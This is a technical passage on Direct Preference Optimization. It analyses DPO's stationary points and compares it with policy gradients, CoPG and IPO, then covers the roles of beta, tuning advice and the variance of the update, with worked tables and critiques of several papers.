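With more than two responses, the total update is a sum over pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = sigmoid(r_1 − r_2), so every term is zero when h = r_1 − r_2 for all pairs. The optimal policy π_r of the KL-regularised objective satisfies this condition. Calandriello and colleagues prove that π_r is a stationary point of DPO whatever distribution generated the responses, and the only solution if that distribution gives every response a positive probability. (Their theorem statement has "IPO" in one place where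 the proof treats DPO.) If some responses never appear in the data, there are infinitely many other solutions.

When the preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the terms can sum to zero but cannot all be zero individually, and the point where they sum to zero depends on which policy generated the data. The pooled preferences of the three judges from earlier form a cycle, with two thirds preferring y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1. If the data contain all three responses equally often, each wins half its comparisons and DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If instead 80% of the sampled responses are y1 and 10% each are y2 and y3, the terms sum to zero when y3 has a margin of h = 0.96 over y2, because y3 is mostly compared with y1 and usually beats it. The fitted model then predicts that y3 beats y2 72% of the time, although two thirds of the judges prefer y2.

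### The first on-policy step raises the win rate

Now let the current policy generate both responses, and let training start from the reference policy, so that h = 0 for every pair. The expected update is

β E[(p(y_1 beats y_2) − ½)(s_1 − s_2)]

= 2β E[(p(y_1 beats y_2) − ½) s_1]

= 2β E[p(y_1 beats y_2) s_1]

Swapping the names of the two responses changes the sign of p − ½, so the s_1 and s_2 terms contribute equally. This gives the second line. The third line follows because the score has mean zero under the policy.

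The last expectation is a REINFORCE gradient in which the reward of y_1 is its probability of beating y_2. Let W be the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, meaning the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to the copy's. The gradient of W equals this expectation, so the first DPO step on on-policy pairs is 2β∇W. This result doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model and holds even when preferences are cyclic.

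In the running example, 32% of on-policy pairs contain one A and one B. The average update on those pairs is 0.23, so the average over all pairs is 0.074. The gradient of the win rate is half that, 0.037. The win rate is always ½ at this point because the policy is compared with a copy of itself, so only the gradient is informative.

From the second step on, h is no longer zero. In online DPO, the current policy keeps generating fresh pairs while the reference stays fixed, and the expected update becomes 2β E[(p − sigmoid(h)) s_1]. The reward is now the true win probability, p, minus the predicted one, sigmoid(h).

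### Comparison with the KL-regularised policy gradient

For the KL-regularised objective, REINFORCE uses the modified reward R(y) = r(y) − β log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The difference R_1 − R_2 equals r_1 − r_2 − h, so the two-sample leave-one-out estimate of the gradient is

½ (r_1 − r_2 − h)(s_1 − s_2)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label-averaged DPO update for the same pair is

β (sigmoid(r_1 − r_2) − sigmoid(h))(s_1 − s_2)

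Both coefficients compare the true reward difference with the implicit one, but DPO first applies the sigmoid to each difference. Because the sigmoid is increasing, the coefficients have the same sign and are zero at the same margin. The table gives their sizes for β = 1.

| Reward difference | Current h | Policy gradient | DPO, averaged over labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
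| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The ratio is 2β times the average slope of the sigmoid between h and the reward difference. The slope is largest at zero, where it is ¼, so the ratio is at most β/2. When all reward differences and margins are small, the average on-policy DPO update is about β/2 times the KL-regularised policy gradient. For large differences DPO's coefficient levels off, and in the last row it is almost zero although the margin is still 2 short of its target.

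If the model can fit every pair, the squashing affects only the path and speed of training. If it cannot, because the pairs share parameters, the squashing also changes the final compromise between them.

### A squared loss removes the squashing

DPO is a logistic regression of labels on the implicit reward margin. If the rewards themselves are available, one can fit the margin to the reward difference by ordinary least squares. The loss (r_1 − r_2 − h)²/(4β) has the descent direction

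½ (r_1 − r_2 − h)(s_1 − s_2)

since ∇h = β(s_1 − s_2). This is the two-sample policy gradient with no sigmoid and no leftover factor.

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, built a training method, CoPG, on this loss. They write it as a product of rewards and log-ratios, which they maximise. Completing the square turns this objective into −(r_1 − r_2 − h)²/(2β) plus a constant. The gradient is (r_1 − r_2 − h)(s_1 − s_2), twice the leave-one-out estimate above. They call this exactly the two-sample RLOO gradient, which is right if one sums over the two responses instead of averaging.

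Unlike a policy gradient, the squared loss can use responses that the current policy did not generate. Every square is zero at π_r, so π_r minimises the loss for any mixture of pairs. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that π_r is the unique optimum if the reference policy and the two distributions supplying the responses all give positive probability to the same set of responses. The proof needs no importance ratios, so the data can include human-written text, which has no sampling probabilities.

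This is consistent with the earlier finding that off-policy baselines change the expected update, because CoPG allows only one baseline. For each response, it subtracts the average modified reward of the paired responses from the response's own modified reward. Off-policy, any other baseline generally moves the optimum. Applying the same idea to more than two responses leads to an off-policy derivation of group-relative REINFORCE.

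### IPO: the squared loss with labels in place of rewards

If only labels are available, we can assign a reward of +¼ to the chosen response and −¼ to the rejected one. The squared loss is then (½ − h)², up to a constant factor. Flet-Berliac and colleagues point out that this is the loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023 as an alternative to DPO. Rewards of +1 and −1 would change the target for h from ½ to 2, which is equivalent to running IPO with β divided by four.

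A label for y_1 now gives the coefficient ½ − h, and a label for y_2 gives −(½ + h). Weighted by p and 1 − p, they average to

p − ½ − h

IPO's average update stops at h = p − ½, whereas DPO's stops at h = log(p/(1 − p)). For A and B, h is 0.23 under IPO and 1 under DPO, so with β = 1 IPO raises the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.24 and DPO raises it to 0.40. As p approaches 1, IPO's margin approaches ½ while DPO's grows without limit. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) describes IPO as replacing DPO's unbounded function of the preference probability with the identity, which is bounded.

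With many responses, IPO maximises the win rate against the source of the data, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Calandriello and colleagues studied an online version, in which the current policy generates both responses, and proved that its expected update points along the gradient of W − β KL at every step. The first DPO step on on-policy pairs points the same way, because the KL term has zero gradient at the reference, but later steps generally do not. Calandriello and colleagues also showed that, for two responses, online IPO and online DPO converge to different policies unless p = ½.

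They also compared IPO and DPO on summarisation, using a 770-million-parameter policy. A separate preference model estimated p for each fresh pair, and they weighted the losses for the two possible labels by p and 1 − p, so training used the label-averaged update directly. The IPO summaries beat the DPO ones in 61% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2, with a standard deviation of about 4 points across pairs of training runs.

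The best β in their sweep was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. The stopping points may explain this difference. For any p other than ½, log(p/(1 − p)) is more than four times p − ½ in magnitude, so DPO needs a β more than four times as large to reach the same log-ratio margin. The same β therefore regularises the two methods by different amounts, and comparing them at equal β would unfairly favour one of them.

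### Testing Contrastive Policy Gradient

Flet-Berliac and colleagues first tested CoPG on a problem with three actions, whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy was uniform and β was 0.5, so the optimal policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The 10,000 training pairs came from two distributions, which chose the worst action 70% and 90% of the time respectively.

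CoPG reached the optimum. A policy gradient without a baseline, applied to the same data, made the policy worse than at the start. All rewards were positive and the worst action made up most of the data, so most updates reinforced it. Subtracting the policy's expected reward as a baseline helped, but the method still converged to the wrong policy, even though the experimenters computed the baseline exactly.

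IPO also missed the optimum, as expected from its different target. Its updates on these data balance at probabilities of about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.22. The experiment did not include DPO, but DPO's average update would vanish at the same policy as CoPG's because the preference labels were random draws from the Bradley-Terry model.

The larger experiment used Llama 2 7B and a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the ground truth. CoPG trained on its scores, while DPO and IPO trained only on the ranking of each pair by score. After separate sweeps over β, CoPG reached the highest reward, and did so fastest, followed by IPO and then DPO. On a second dataset, of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, CoPG also achieved higher reward at a lower KL divergence. When β was too low, the reward of CoPG's summaries dropped, but the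 drop was not visible in the validation loss and could only be detected by generating text.

These results show that CoPG optimises a given score well from a fixed dataset, but not that its summaries are better, because the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the evaluation. The comparison with DPO also mixes the effect of the different loss with that of the additional information in the scores.

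Flet-Berliac and colleagues attribute DPO's low reward to this missing information and suggest that DPO would need several rankings of the same pair to converge. That would be true in the three-action problem, where the labels are random. But ranking by a fixed score always produces the same winner, so repeating it would not reveal the size of the gap.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later use of CoPG in which a judge model gives discrete ratings, which often tie. DPO has no label for a tie, but CoPG sets the target margin to zero and moves the two log-ratios closer together.

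### Narrow and wide wins

The labels record which response won, but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this omission does not change the order of responses to a single prompt, because a higher reward always means a higher win rate. It matters when updates for different prompts conflict over the same parameters.

Suppose one parameter controls a stylistic habit, such as leaving out caveats. On nine prompts the habit raises the reward by 0.1, and on a tenth it lowers the reward by 5 because the missing caveat was important. Assume each pair has a score difference of 1 in this parameter. The table gives the total coefficient at the first step with β = 1, and repeats the calculation with thirty small improvements instead of nine.

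| Signal | 9 narrow wins, 1 wide loss | 30 narrow wins, 1 wide loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total change in reward | −4.1 | −2.0 |
| Policy gradient from reward differences | −2.05 | −1.00 |
| DPO, labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model | −0.27 | +0.26 |
| DPO, labels from ranking by reward | +4.0 | +14.5 |

The policy gradient discourages the habit in both cases. DPO with deterministic labels encourages it in both, because it counts wins regardless of their size. With random labels, DPO discourages the habit in the first case but encourages it in the second. The randomness helps because a response that is better by 0.1 wins only 52.5% of comparisons, so its labels mostly cancel. DPO still fails in the second case because the sigmoid caps the weight of the large loss at ½, so enough small gains can outweigh it.

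Recovering reward sizes also takes many labels. Distinguishing a win rate of 52.5% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels for the same pair. When a preference dataset has only one label per pair, the model has to generalise across similar pairs. Where a reliable numerical score exists, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes, reducing it to labels discards information that the squared loss could use.

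### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only under a condition?

The averaged update also allows a check of a recent objection to DPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO hides an assumption, namely that the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The KL penalty can prevent this if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. The condition for it not to happen is

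log π_ref(w|x)/π_ref(l|x) > −(r(w) − r(l))/β

They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if this holds for every pair in the data.

Suppose the reward difference is 1, β = 1, and the reference policy gives the chosen response one tenth of the probability of the rejected one. This pair violates the condition because the log of 1/10 is −2.3, which is below −1. RLHF multiplies the reference odds by exp(1), so its optimum has odds of 0.27 and still favours the rejected response. The table compares the two updates on the way to this optimum, using the label-averaged version for DPO.

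| Odds of chosen to rejected | h | DPO coefficient | Policy-gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference) | 0 | +0.23 | +0.50 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | −0.18 | −0.65 |
| 10 | 4.6 | −0.26 | −1.80 |

Both methods stop at odds of 0.27, and both would pull the policy back if it went further. They share this optimum even though the condition fails, because DPO's derivation uses only the difference between the policy's log-odds and the reference's, not the sign of the policy's log-odds.

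Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution is valid whatever this sign is. They attribute the disagreement instead to the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so its optimum lies at infinity, while that of RLHF is finite. This is true for a pair whose labels all agree, but it doesn't depend on their condition. If the reference favoured the chosen response by 10 to 1, the condition would hold and the RLHF optimum would have odds of 27, but with unanimous labels DPO would still push the margin towards infinity. The "if and only if" therefore fails in both directions.

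The critique is partly right, because a falling DPO loss does not mean that the model has come to prefer the chosen response. At odds of 0.27, the loss on a pair labelled for the chosen response is 0.31, less than half its starting value, but the policy still gives the rejected response almost four times the probability. The DPO loss measures improvement over the reference, so a policy can have an implicit reward accuracy of 100% and still rank every pair the wrong way. Developers who want the order reversed must use a better reference, a different objective or a smaller β (any value below 0.43 in this example). RLHF has the same limitation because the two methods share an objective.

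Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with β = 0.1. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 47 nats, whereas the reward term averaged 0.20. The log-odds compare whole responses, whose log-probabilities fall with length, so much of the spread may reflect differences in length rather than a meaningful preference between the responses. A reward term of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies an average reward difference of 0.02, or a win rate of 50.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. Labels in a curated dataset are unlikely to be that close to random, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. Rescaling them would reduce the number of violations, but many would remain with a spread of 47 nats.

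Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a positive margin from h inside the DPO loss, so that training pushes further towards the chosen response. CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while DPO won 28.9%. The gap was wider when they first damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the data for this fine-tuning, CPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%.

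This is evidence that going beyond the KL-regularised optimum can help when the reference is poor, but the experiments include no RLHF run, so they don't show that DPO misses that optimum. The printed margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(w|x) + 1/π_ref(l|x). For a 200-token response in which each token has probability one half, 1/π_ref is about 10^60. A margin that large would fix the weight at 1 on every pair, so the experiments presumably used some normalisation that the formula omits.

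*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies training methods by what they match: the target distribution itself, rewards, reward differences or preference probabilities. Each category needs less information about the reward than the one before it. IPO matches reward differences and DPO matches preference probabilities, which agrees with the squared and logistic losses above. The classification helps in choosing a method to suit the available feedback.

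They also claim that training on a fixed dataset moves DPO's target away from π_r. They show that DPO's loss differs by extra terms from one that matches preference probabilities on pairs from the current policy, and conclude that the optima differ too. But different losses can share an optimum, just as x² and 2x² both have their minimum at zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, π_r fits every pair perfectly, so changing how often each pair appears cannot make another policy fit better. Calandriello and colleagues confirm this with a theorem.

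The source of the data does affect the result when that theorem's assumptions fail. They can fail because preferences are cyclic, the model cannot fit all pairs at once, there are too few labels to average out the noise, or the data lack responses that the policy can produce. Zeng and colleagues' warning that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent in general concerns the last case. Calandriello and colleagues give an extreme version: if even one possible response is missing from the data, some policies minimise the DPO loss while giving almost no probability to any response in the data.

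## Choosing beta: step size, pair weighting and distance from the reference

In the DPO update, β sigmoid(−βm) (s(w) − s(l)), β appears both in front of the sigmoid and inside it. It affects how large the steps are, which pairs dominate them and how far the policy finally moves from the reference. These effects can oppose each other, which is partly why published advice on β conflicts.

### Three roles of one number

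The β in front of the DPO gradient sets the step size. At the start of training every pair has a weight of ½, so the first gradient is proportional to β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The average size of the first gradient, divided by β, stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

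The β inside the sigmoid sets how fast the pair weight falls as the margin m grows. The weight drops from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.27 at 1/β nats and 0.05 at about 2.9/β nats. With β = 0.01 these margins are 100 and 290 nats, and with β = 0.5 they are 2 and 6.

The inner β also sets the target margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model the average update vanishes when βm equals the reward difference, so training settles at m = (r_1 − r_2)/β. A reward difference of 1 gives a target of 100 nats at β = 0.01, 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same account in words: with a smaller β, the model must lower the probability of the rejected response further to fit the same preference probability. (Raising the chosen response would serve equally well, because only the margin counts.)

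The table gives the full coefficient, β sigmoid(−βm).

| β | m = −10 | m = 0 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.00067 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0033 | 7 × 10^−12 |

When the margin is zero or negative, a larger β always gives a larger coefficient. At a margin of 10 nats the middle value gives the largest one, and at 50 nats the smallest β does. To find the peak for a fixed positive margin, write u = βm, so that the coefficient is (1/m) × u/(1 + e^u). Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

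1 + e^u = u e^u, or u = 1 + e^(−u)

The solution is u ≈ 1.28, so the coefficient peaks at β = 1.28/m, where it equals 0.28/m. The peak is at β = 0.13 for a margin of 10 nats and at β = 0.026 for 50 nats. As margins grow during training, the β that gives the largest update shrinks.

The right β also depends on how consistent the judges are. Kruzhilov writes β as λ/s, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and s is the scale of the judges' noise. Only this ratio can be estimated from the labels. If a developer replaces human raters with an AI judge that has the same preferences but half the noise, the log-odds of every label double, so β must also double to keep the target margins the same.

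### The two limits

As β goes to zero, the pair weight tends to ½ and the update becomes (β/2)(s(w) − s(l)). Apart from the learning rate, this is REINFORCE with constant rewards of +1 and −1. Kruzhilov shows that the weight differs from ½ by at most β|m|/4, so with β = 0.001 it stays between 0.475 and 0.525 for every margin up to 100 nats. The limiting update is the same as in Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline, and it has no term that slows the policy's change.

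The outcome in practice depends on the learning rate. If it stays fixed under plain gradient descent, the steps shrink along with β and the model hardly moves. If it rises in proportion to 1/β, the model moves without limit. Kruzhilov makes the second case explicit by dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant:

(1/β) log((1 + e^(−βm))/2)

This loss has the same minimiser as the DPO loss for any positive β. As β goes to zero, it becomes −m/2, which has no lower bound. In Kruzhilov's runs, training on this linear loss was less stable than training at any positive β.

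For very large β, the weight tends to 1 when m is negative and to 0 when m is positive. The loss divided by β tends to max(−m, 0), a hinge loss. All pairs contribute to the first step. After that, the only pairs that contribute are those the policy ranks worse than the reference does. At β = 5, a margin of one nat lowers the weight to 0.007. Later updates mostly correct pairs whose margins have been made negative by other pairs' updates, and the policy stays close to the reference.

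In the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho analyses a hinge version of DPO and finds almost no learning when the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Cho wrongly extends this result to the original DPO loss, where the initial weight is ½ rather than zero. Cho also gives the reference log-odds a separate scale, γ. If γ is much larger than β, training concentrates on pairs that the reference already orders correctly. Ordinary DPO does not have this asymmetry, because γ = β and every pair starts at h = 0, whichever way the reference ranks it.

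### What the optimiser does to the front factor

Plain gradient descent passes the front factor straight on to the parameters. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely removes it. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant ε. Let g be the gradient without its leading β, and let a bar denote a running average. Kruzhilov's derivation then gives the step as

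η β ḡ / (β √(avg g²) + ε) = η ḡ / (√(avg g²) + ε/β)

where η is the learning rate. β drops out unless ε/β is comparable to the typical size of g. With the default ε of 10^−8, Kruzhilov estimated that Adam's step falls to half at β ≈ 10^−5 for a Mamba-2 model and at β ≈ 6.5 × 10^−7 for Qwen3, both at the start of training. The thresholds fell further as gradients grew. For β between 0.01 and 0.2, then, Adam leaves only the weighting of pairs and the target margin.

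Adam also offsets slow changes in weight that all pairs share. If every pair's weight shrinks tenfold over several thousand steps, both running averages shrink too, and the step stays about the same length. A small average pair weight is therefore weaker evidence that training has stopped under Adam than under plain gradient descent. The pairs' relative weights still affect the update.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, changes how β affects step length mainly under plain gradient descent. Suppose the batch gradient without its leading β has norm 20 and the limit is 1. The length of the first step then grows with β until β reaches 0.05 and is the same for all larger values, such as 0.1 and 0.5. Under Adam, clipping that scales every gradient by the same factor cancels out, as the leading β does. Clipping only some batches reduces their influence, and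 a larger β makes more batches exceed the limit.

Kruzhilov's main sweep used plain gradient descent, so all three roles of β are visible. It trained the same Qwen3 model for six epochs on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 24. The table shows results on held-out pairs for six of the fourteen values of β. The last column is β times the mean margin.

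| β | KL from the reference, per token | Mean margin m (nats) | Mean implicit reward margin βm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 22 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 | 3.7 |

The policy moved furthest at an intermediate β. To explain this, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once its coefficient falls below a threshold τ, which reflects the learning rate, the noise in the updates and the length of the run. Solving β sigmoid(−βm) = τ gives a final margin of

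m = log(β/τ − 1)/β

If β is below 2τ, the coefficient is under the threshold from the start and the policy barely moves. The final margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ, where βm is again 1.28. With τ ≈ 0.0006, the formula reproduces the shape of the sweep. The fit used the same data and left the height of the curve free, so the match shows only that the formula is consistent with the sweep. Because τ changes with the learning rate and the length of training, the peak near β = 0.0025 is not a recommended value.

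The KL distance a DPO run reaches depends on both β and optimisation. Lambert describes this distance as static and set explicitly by β, but β sets only the target. In this sweep, runs with β = 0.001 and β = 0.02 ended at similar distances, 0.35 and 0.29 nats per token.

### Bold or cautious?

Sources disagree about whether a larger β makes updates more or less aggressive. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes that a large β makes the policy move aggressively and risks forgetting, but a table later in the same chapter labels β = 0.01 "very aggressive" and β = 0.5 "very conservative". According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the policy to the reference. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, likewise treats a larger β as more "alignment pressure". Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, and *TrueBrief*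 (2026) instead treat a low β as the aggressive setting.

Under plain gradient descent, a larger β makes the first steps longer but sets a target margin closer to the reference. If training is short or the learning rate is low, the longer steps leave the policy further from the reference. In Kruzhilov's sweep this happens below β = 0.0025. Above that value the closer target has the larger effect, and raising β keeps the policy closer. With Adam and the usual values of β, the factor of β at the front of the gradient cancels, so a larger β generally keeps the policy closer to the reference. A large β also gives nearly full weight to pairs on which the policy favours the preferred response less than the reference does, and almost none to the rest.

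Pollanen states that a larger β weakens the pull towards the reference. In the penalised objective the opposite holds, because β multiplies the KL penalty. Pollanen's own results may also contradict the statement. For Mistral 7B, the final preference margin was 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1. If these are implicit reward margins, which the standard code multiplies by β, the underlying log-ratio margins were 2,800 and 83 nats, so the policy moved much further from the reference at the lower β.

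### Labels that never conflict

The target margin is finite only if some labels disagree. If they all agree, the target is infinite at any β, because the coefficient β sigmoid(−βm) becomes small but stays positive.

If we treat G, the squared length of the score difference, as constant, each step of plain gradient descent on a single pair adds about ηβ²G sigmoid(−h) to h. Once h is large, sigmoid(−h) is close to e^(−h), and h grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps then adds log 2 to h, or 0.69/β nats to the margin. A larger β therefore slows the drift without stopping it, with each doubling adding 69 nats at β = 0.01, 7 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 0.5.

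Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a flexible enough model can fit every label without contradiction, even if the judges would often disagree when asked again. Conflicts between similar pairs limit this fitting somewhat, as does stopping training early. Roitman's example recipe allows only one epoch because DPO overfits quickly. The handbook also says that the margin stabilises around 1/(2β), but this is the target of IPO, not DPO.

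Conservative DPO (cDPO) and IPO change the loss so that m has a finite target. cDPO assumes that a fraction ε of labels is wrong, which changes the coefficient to β(1 − ε − sigmoid(βm)). Training then stops at m = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, or 22 nats for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. IPO stops at 5 nats for the same β. Switching to IPO also changes the step size. In the form Kruzhilov lists, (m − 1/(2β))², the initial coefficient is 1/β. At β = 0.1 this is 10, compared with 0.05 for DPO, so under plain gradient descent the same learning rate would give a first step 200 times as long.

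### Experiments that sweep or adapt beta

Wu, Xie and colleagues found that the best β depends on the data. They trained Pythia models for one epoch with a batch size of 64 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the dataset's chosen responses. On the original pairs, whose two responses are often similar in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. When they widened the gap in quality by replacing the rejected responses with text from a fine-tuned Pythia model, a larger β tended to help.

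This fits the behaviour of unanimous labels. When the quality gap between responses is wide, labels rarely disagree, so margins keep growing, and a larger β limits that growth. But the experiment cannot establish this explanation, because replacing the rejected responses changed their source as well as their quality.

Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch:

β_batch = [1 + α(M − M_0)] β_0

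M is the batch's mean implicit reward margin, M_0 is a running average of M, β_0 is usually 0.1, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The method also keeps only 80% of the pairs in each batch, favouring those with typical margins. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO won 51.5% of comparisons. Adapting β alone raised this to 55.2%, filtering alone raised it to 53.4%, and the two together raised it to 57.1%. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 40.4% to 43.4%.

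We can't tell from these gains which role of β was responsible. Adam cancels a constant front factor but not one that changes from batch to batch, so β-DPO also gives more influence to batches with large margins.

Setting β separately for each pair by the same rule lowered the win rate. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with the batch rule and 16.8% with the pair rule. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers. The formula could produce this effect because, with α = 1, a pair whose margin is more than 1 below the running average gets a negative β, and its update then favours the rejected response unless the code imposes a lower bound. *SP^2DPO* also assigns β per pair, but fixes the values before training from an analysis of the pairs' meaning, so margins during training cannot change them.

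In smaller sweeps, the evidence for a particular value can be weak. *TrueBrief* tried β from 0.2 to 0.6 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for summarisation and chose 0.5, although faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) tested 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on a Mistral model that writes nursing notes, and preferred 0.05. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 13.98 at 0.05 and 14.20 at 0.01, with a spread of almost 3 in each case. Only β = 0.05 differed significantly from a supervised baseline after correction for multiple tests, but this does not mean it was significantly better than the other two values. In Calandriello and colleagues' online experiments the best value was 5, so even the order of magnitude of the best β differs between set-ups.

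Pollanen tested thirteen values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter models, training each for 200 steps with a batch size of 4. In the main run, Mistral's score on three logic questions was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which Pollanen describes as a sharp transition. These scores were between 0.04 and 0.16, while five random seeds at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so noise could account for much of the pattern. The Llama 2 result is more useful for tuning. Across the sweep, higher preference margins went with lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91, so choosing β by the margin would have selected one of the worst models on those questions.

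Pollanen also reports lasting damage from a high β. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01 scored −0.12 on logic, whereas models trained for only the 200 steps at β = 0.01 scored +0.29. Because the comparison has no run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, the extra 200 steps alone could explain the difference.

### A procedure for tuning

A sweep over β should not also change the step size. With plain gradient descent, dividing the loss by β prevents this, as does the equivalent change of making the learning rate proportional to 1/β. With Adam, the learning rate should stay fixed, and clipping should not be much more frequent in some runs than in others. Roitman's suggested starting point of β = 0.1, with a range from 0.05 to 0.5, is reasonable for a first pass.

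The training loss can't be used to rank runs with different β, because it depends only on the product βm. Kruzhilov trained two models on the UltraFeedback dataset, the first with β = 0.01 and the second with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. From the first epoch on, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but the first model was about three to four times as far from the reference in KL. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

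The reward margin that standard trainers log is misleading for the same reason. In the HelpSteer3 sweep it rose steadily with β, even where the policy moved less and less. Dividing the logged margin by β converts it to nats. A logged value of 0.5 means 50 nats at β = 0.01 but only 1 nat at β = 0.5.

Together with this margin, three other measurements indicate whether β is the problem: the average of sigmoid(−βm) over held-out pairs, the KL of regularly sampled new responses from the reference, and a judge's scores for those responses.

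| Margin m | Average pair weight | Sampled responses | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0.5 | Unchanged | Steps too small | Raise the learning rate before changing β |
| Large and rising | Near 0.5 | High KL, falling scores | β too low | Raise β |
| A few nats | Near 0 for most pairs | Low KL, little improvement | β too high | Lower β |
| Large and rising | Near 0 | High KL, falling scores | Labels do not conflict | Stop earlier, or use cDPO or IPO |

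Among runs with healthy signals, the best value of β is the one whose sampled responses are judged highest in quality. If two values score equally well within the noise between seeds, the one that gives the lower KL is preferable.

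## Estimating the variance of the update

Two DPO runs with the same β can end with different parameters because each step uses a small random batch of pairs. The average update gives the expected direction of training, and the variance measures how far a single step is likely to be from that average. A gradient has one component per parameter, so its variance here means the sum of the variances of all components.

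### Sources of noise in a batch

A batch of B pairs, each for a different prompt, depends on which prompts come up, which two responses each prompt has, and which response the judge happened to choose. The variances add up:

Var(batch update) = (V_prompt + V_response + V_label)/B

V_prompt measures how much the average update differs between prompts. V_response measures how much it differs between response pairs for the same prompt, and V_label measures how much it differs between possible labels for the same pair.

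The pair, its label and the current parameters determine the pair weight, so the weight adds no randomness of its own. But unequal weights let a few pairs dominate the update, so the batch behaves like a smaller one. Diffusion language models have an additional source of noise because they can only estimate the log-probability of a response. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) separates this noise from the variance due to the preference data.

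Training for more epochs on a fixed dataset averages out the noise from the choice of batches, but not the noise in the data. A pair with the wrong label pushes the policy in the same direction every time it comes up.

### Pairing and the offset of the reward

The leave-one-out pair from the background section uses each response's reward as the baseline for the other. We can work out the effect on the variance for a policy that gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. The scores are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.25.

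Without a baseline, drawing A contributes 0.5 and drawing B contributes 0. The variance is 0.0625 for one sample and 0.031 for the average of two. The leave-one-out pair gives 0.5 when the responses differ and 0 when they are the same. Each happens half the time, so its variance is 0.0625, twice that of the two-sample average without a baseline. The table shows the effect of adding the same constant to both rewards.

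| Rewards for B and A | Two samples, no baseline | Leave-one-out pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 10 and 11 | 13.8 | 0.0625 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Pairing responses cancels any constant offset in the reward, but it doesn't always lower the variance of the update. If the rewards are already centred, the second response only adds noise to the baseline.

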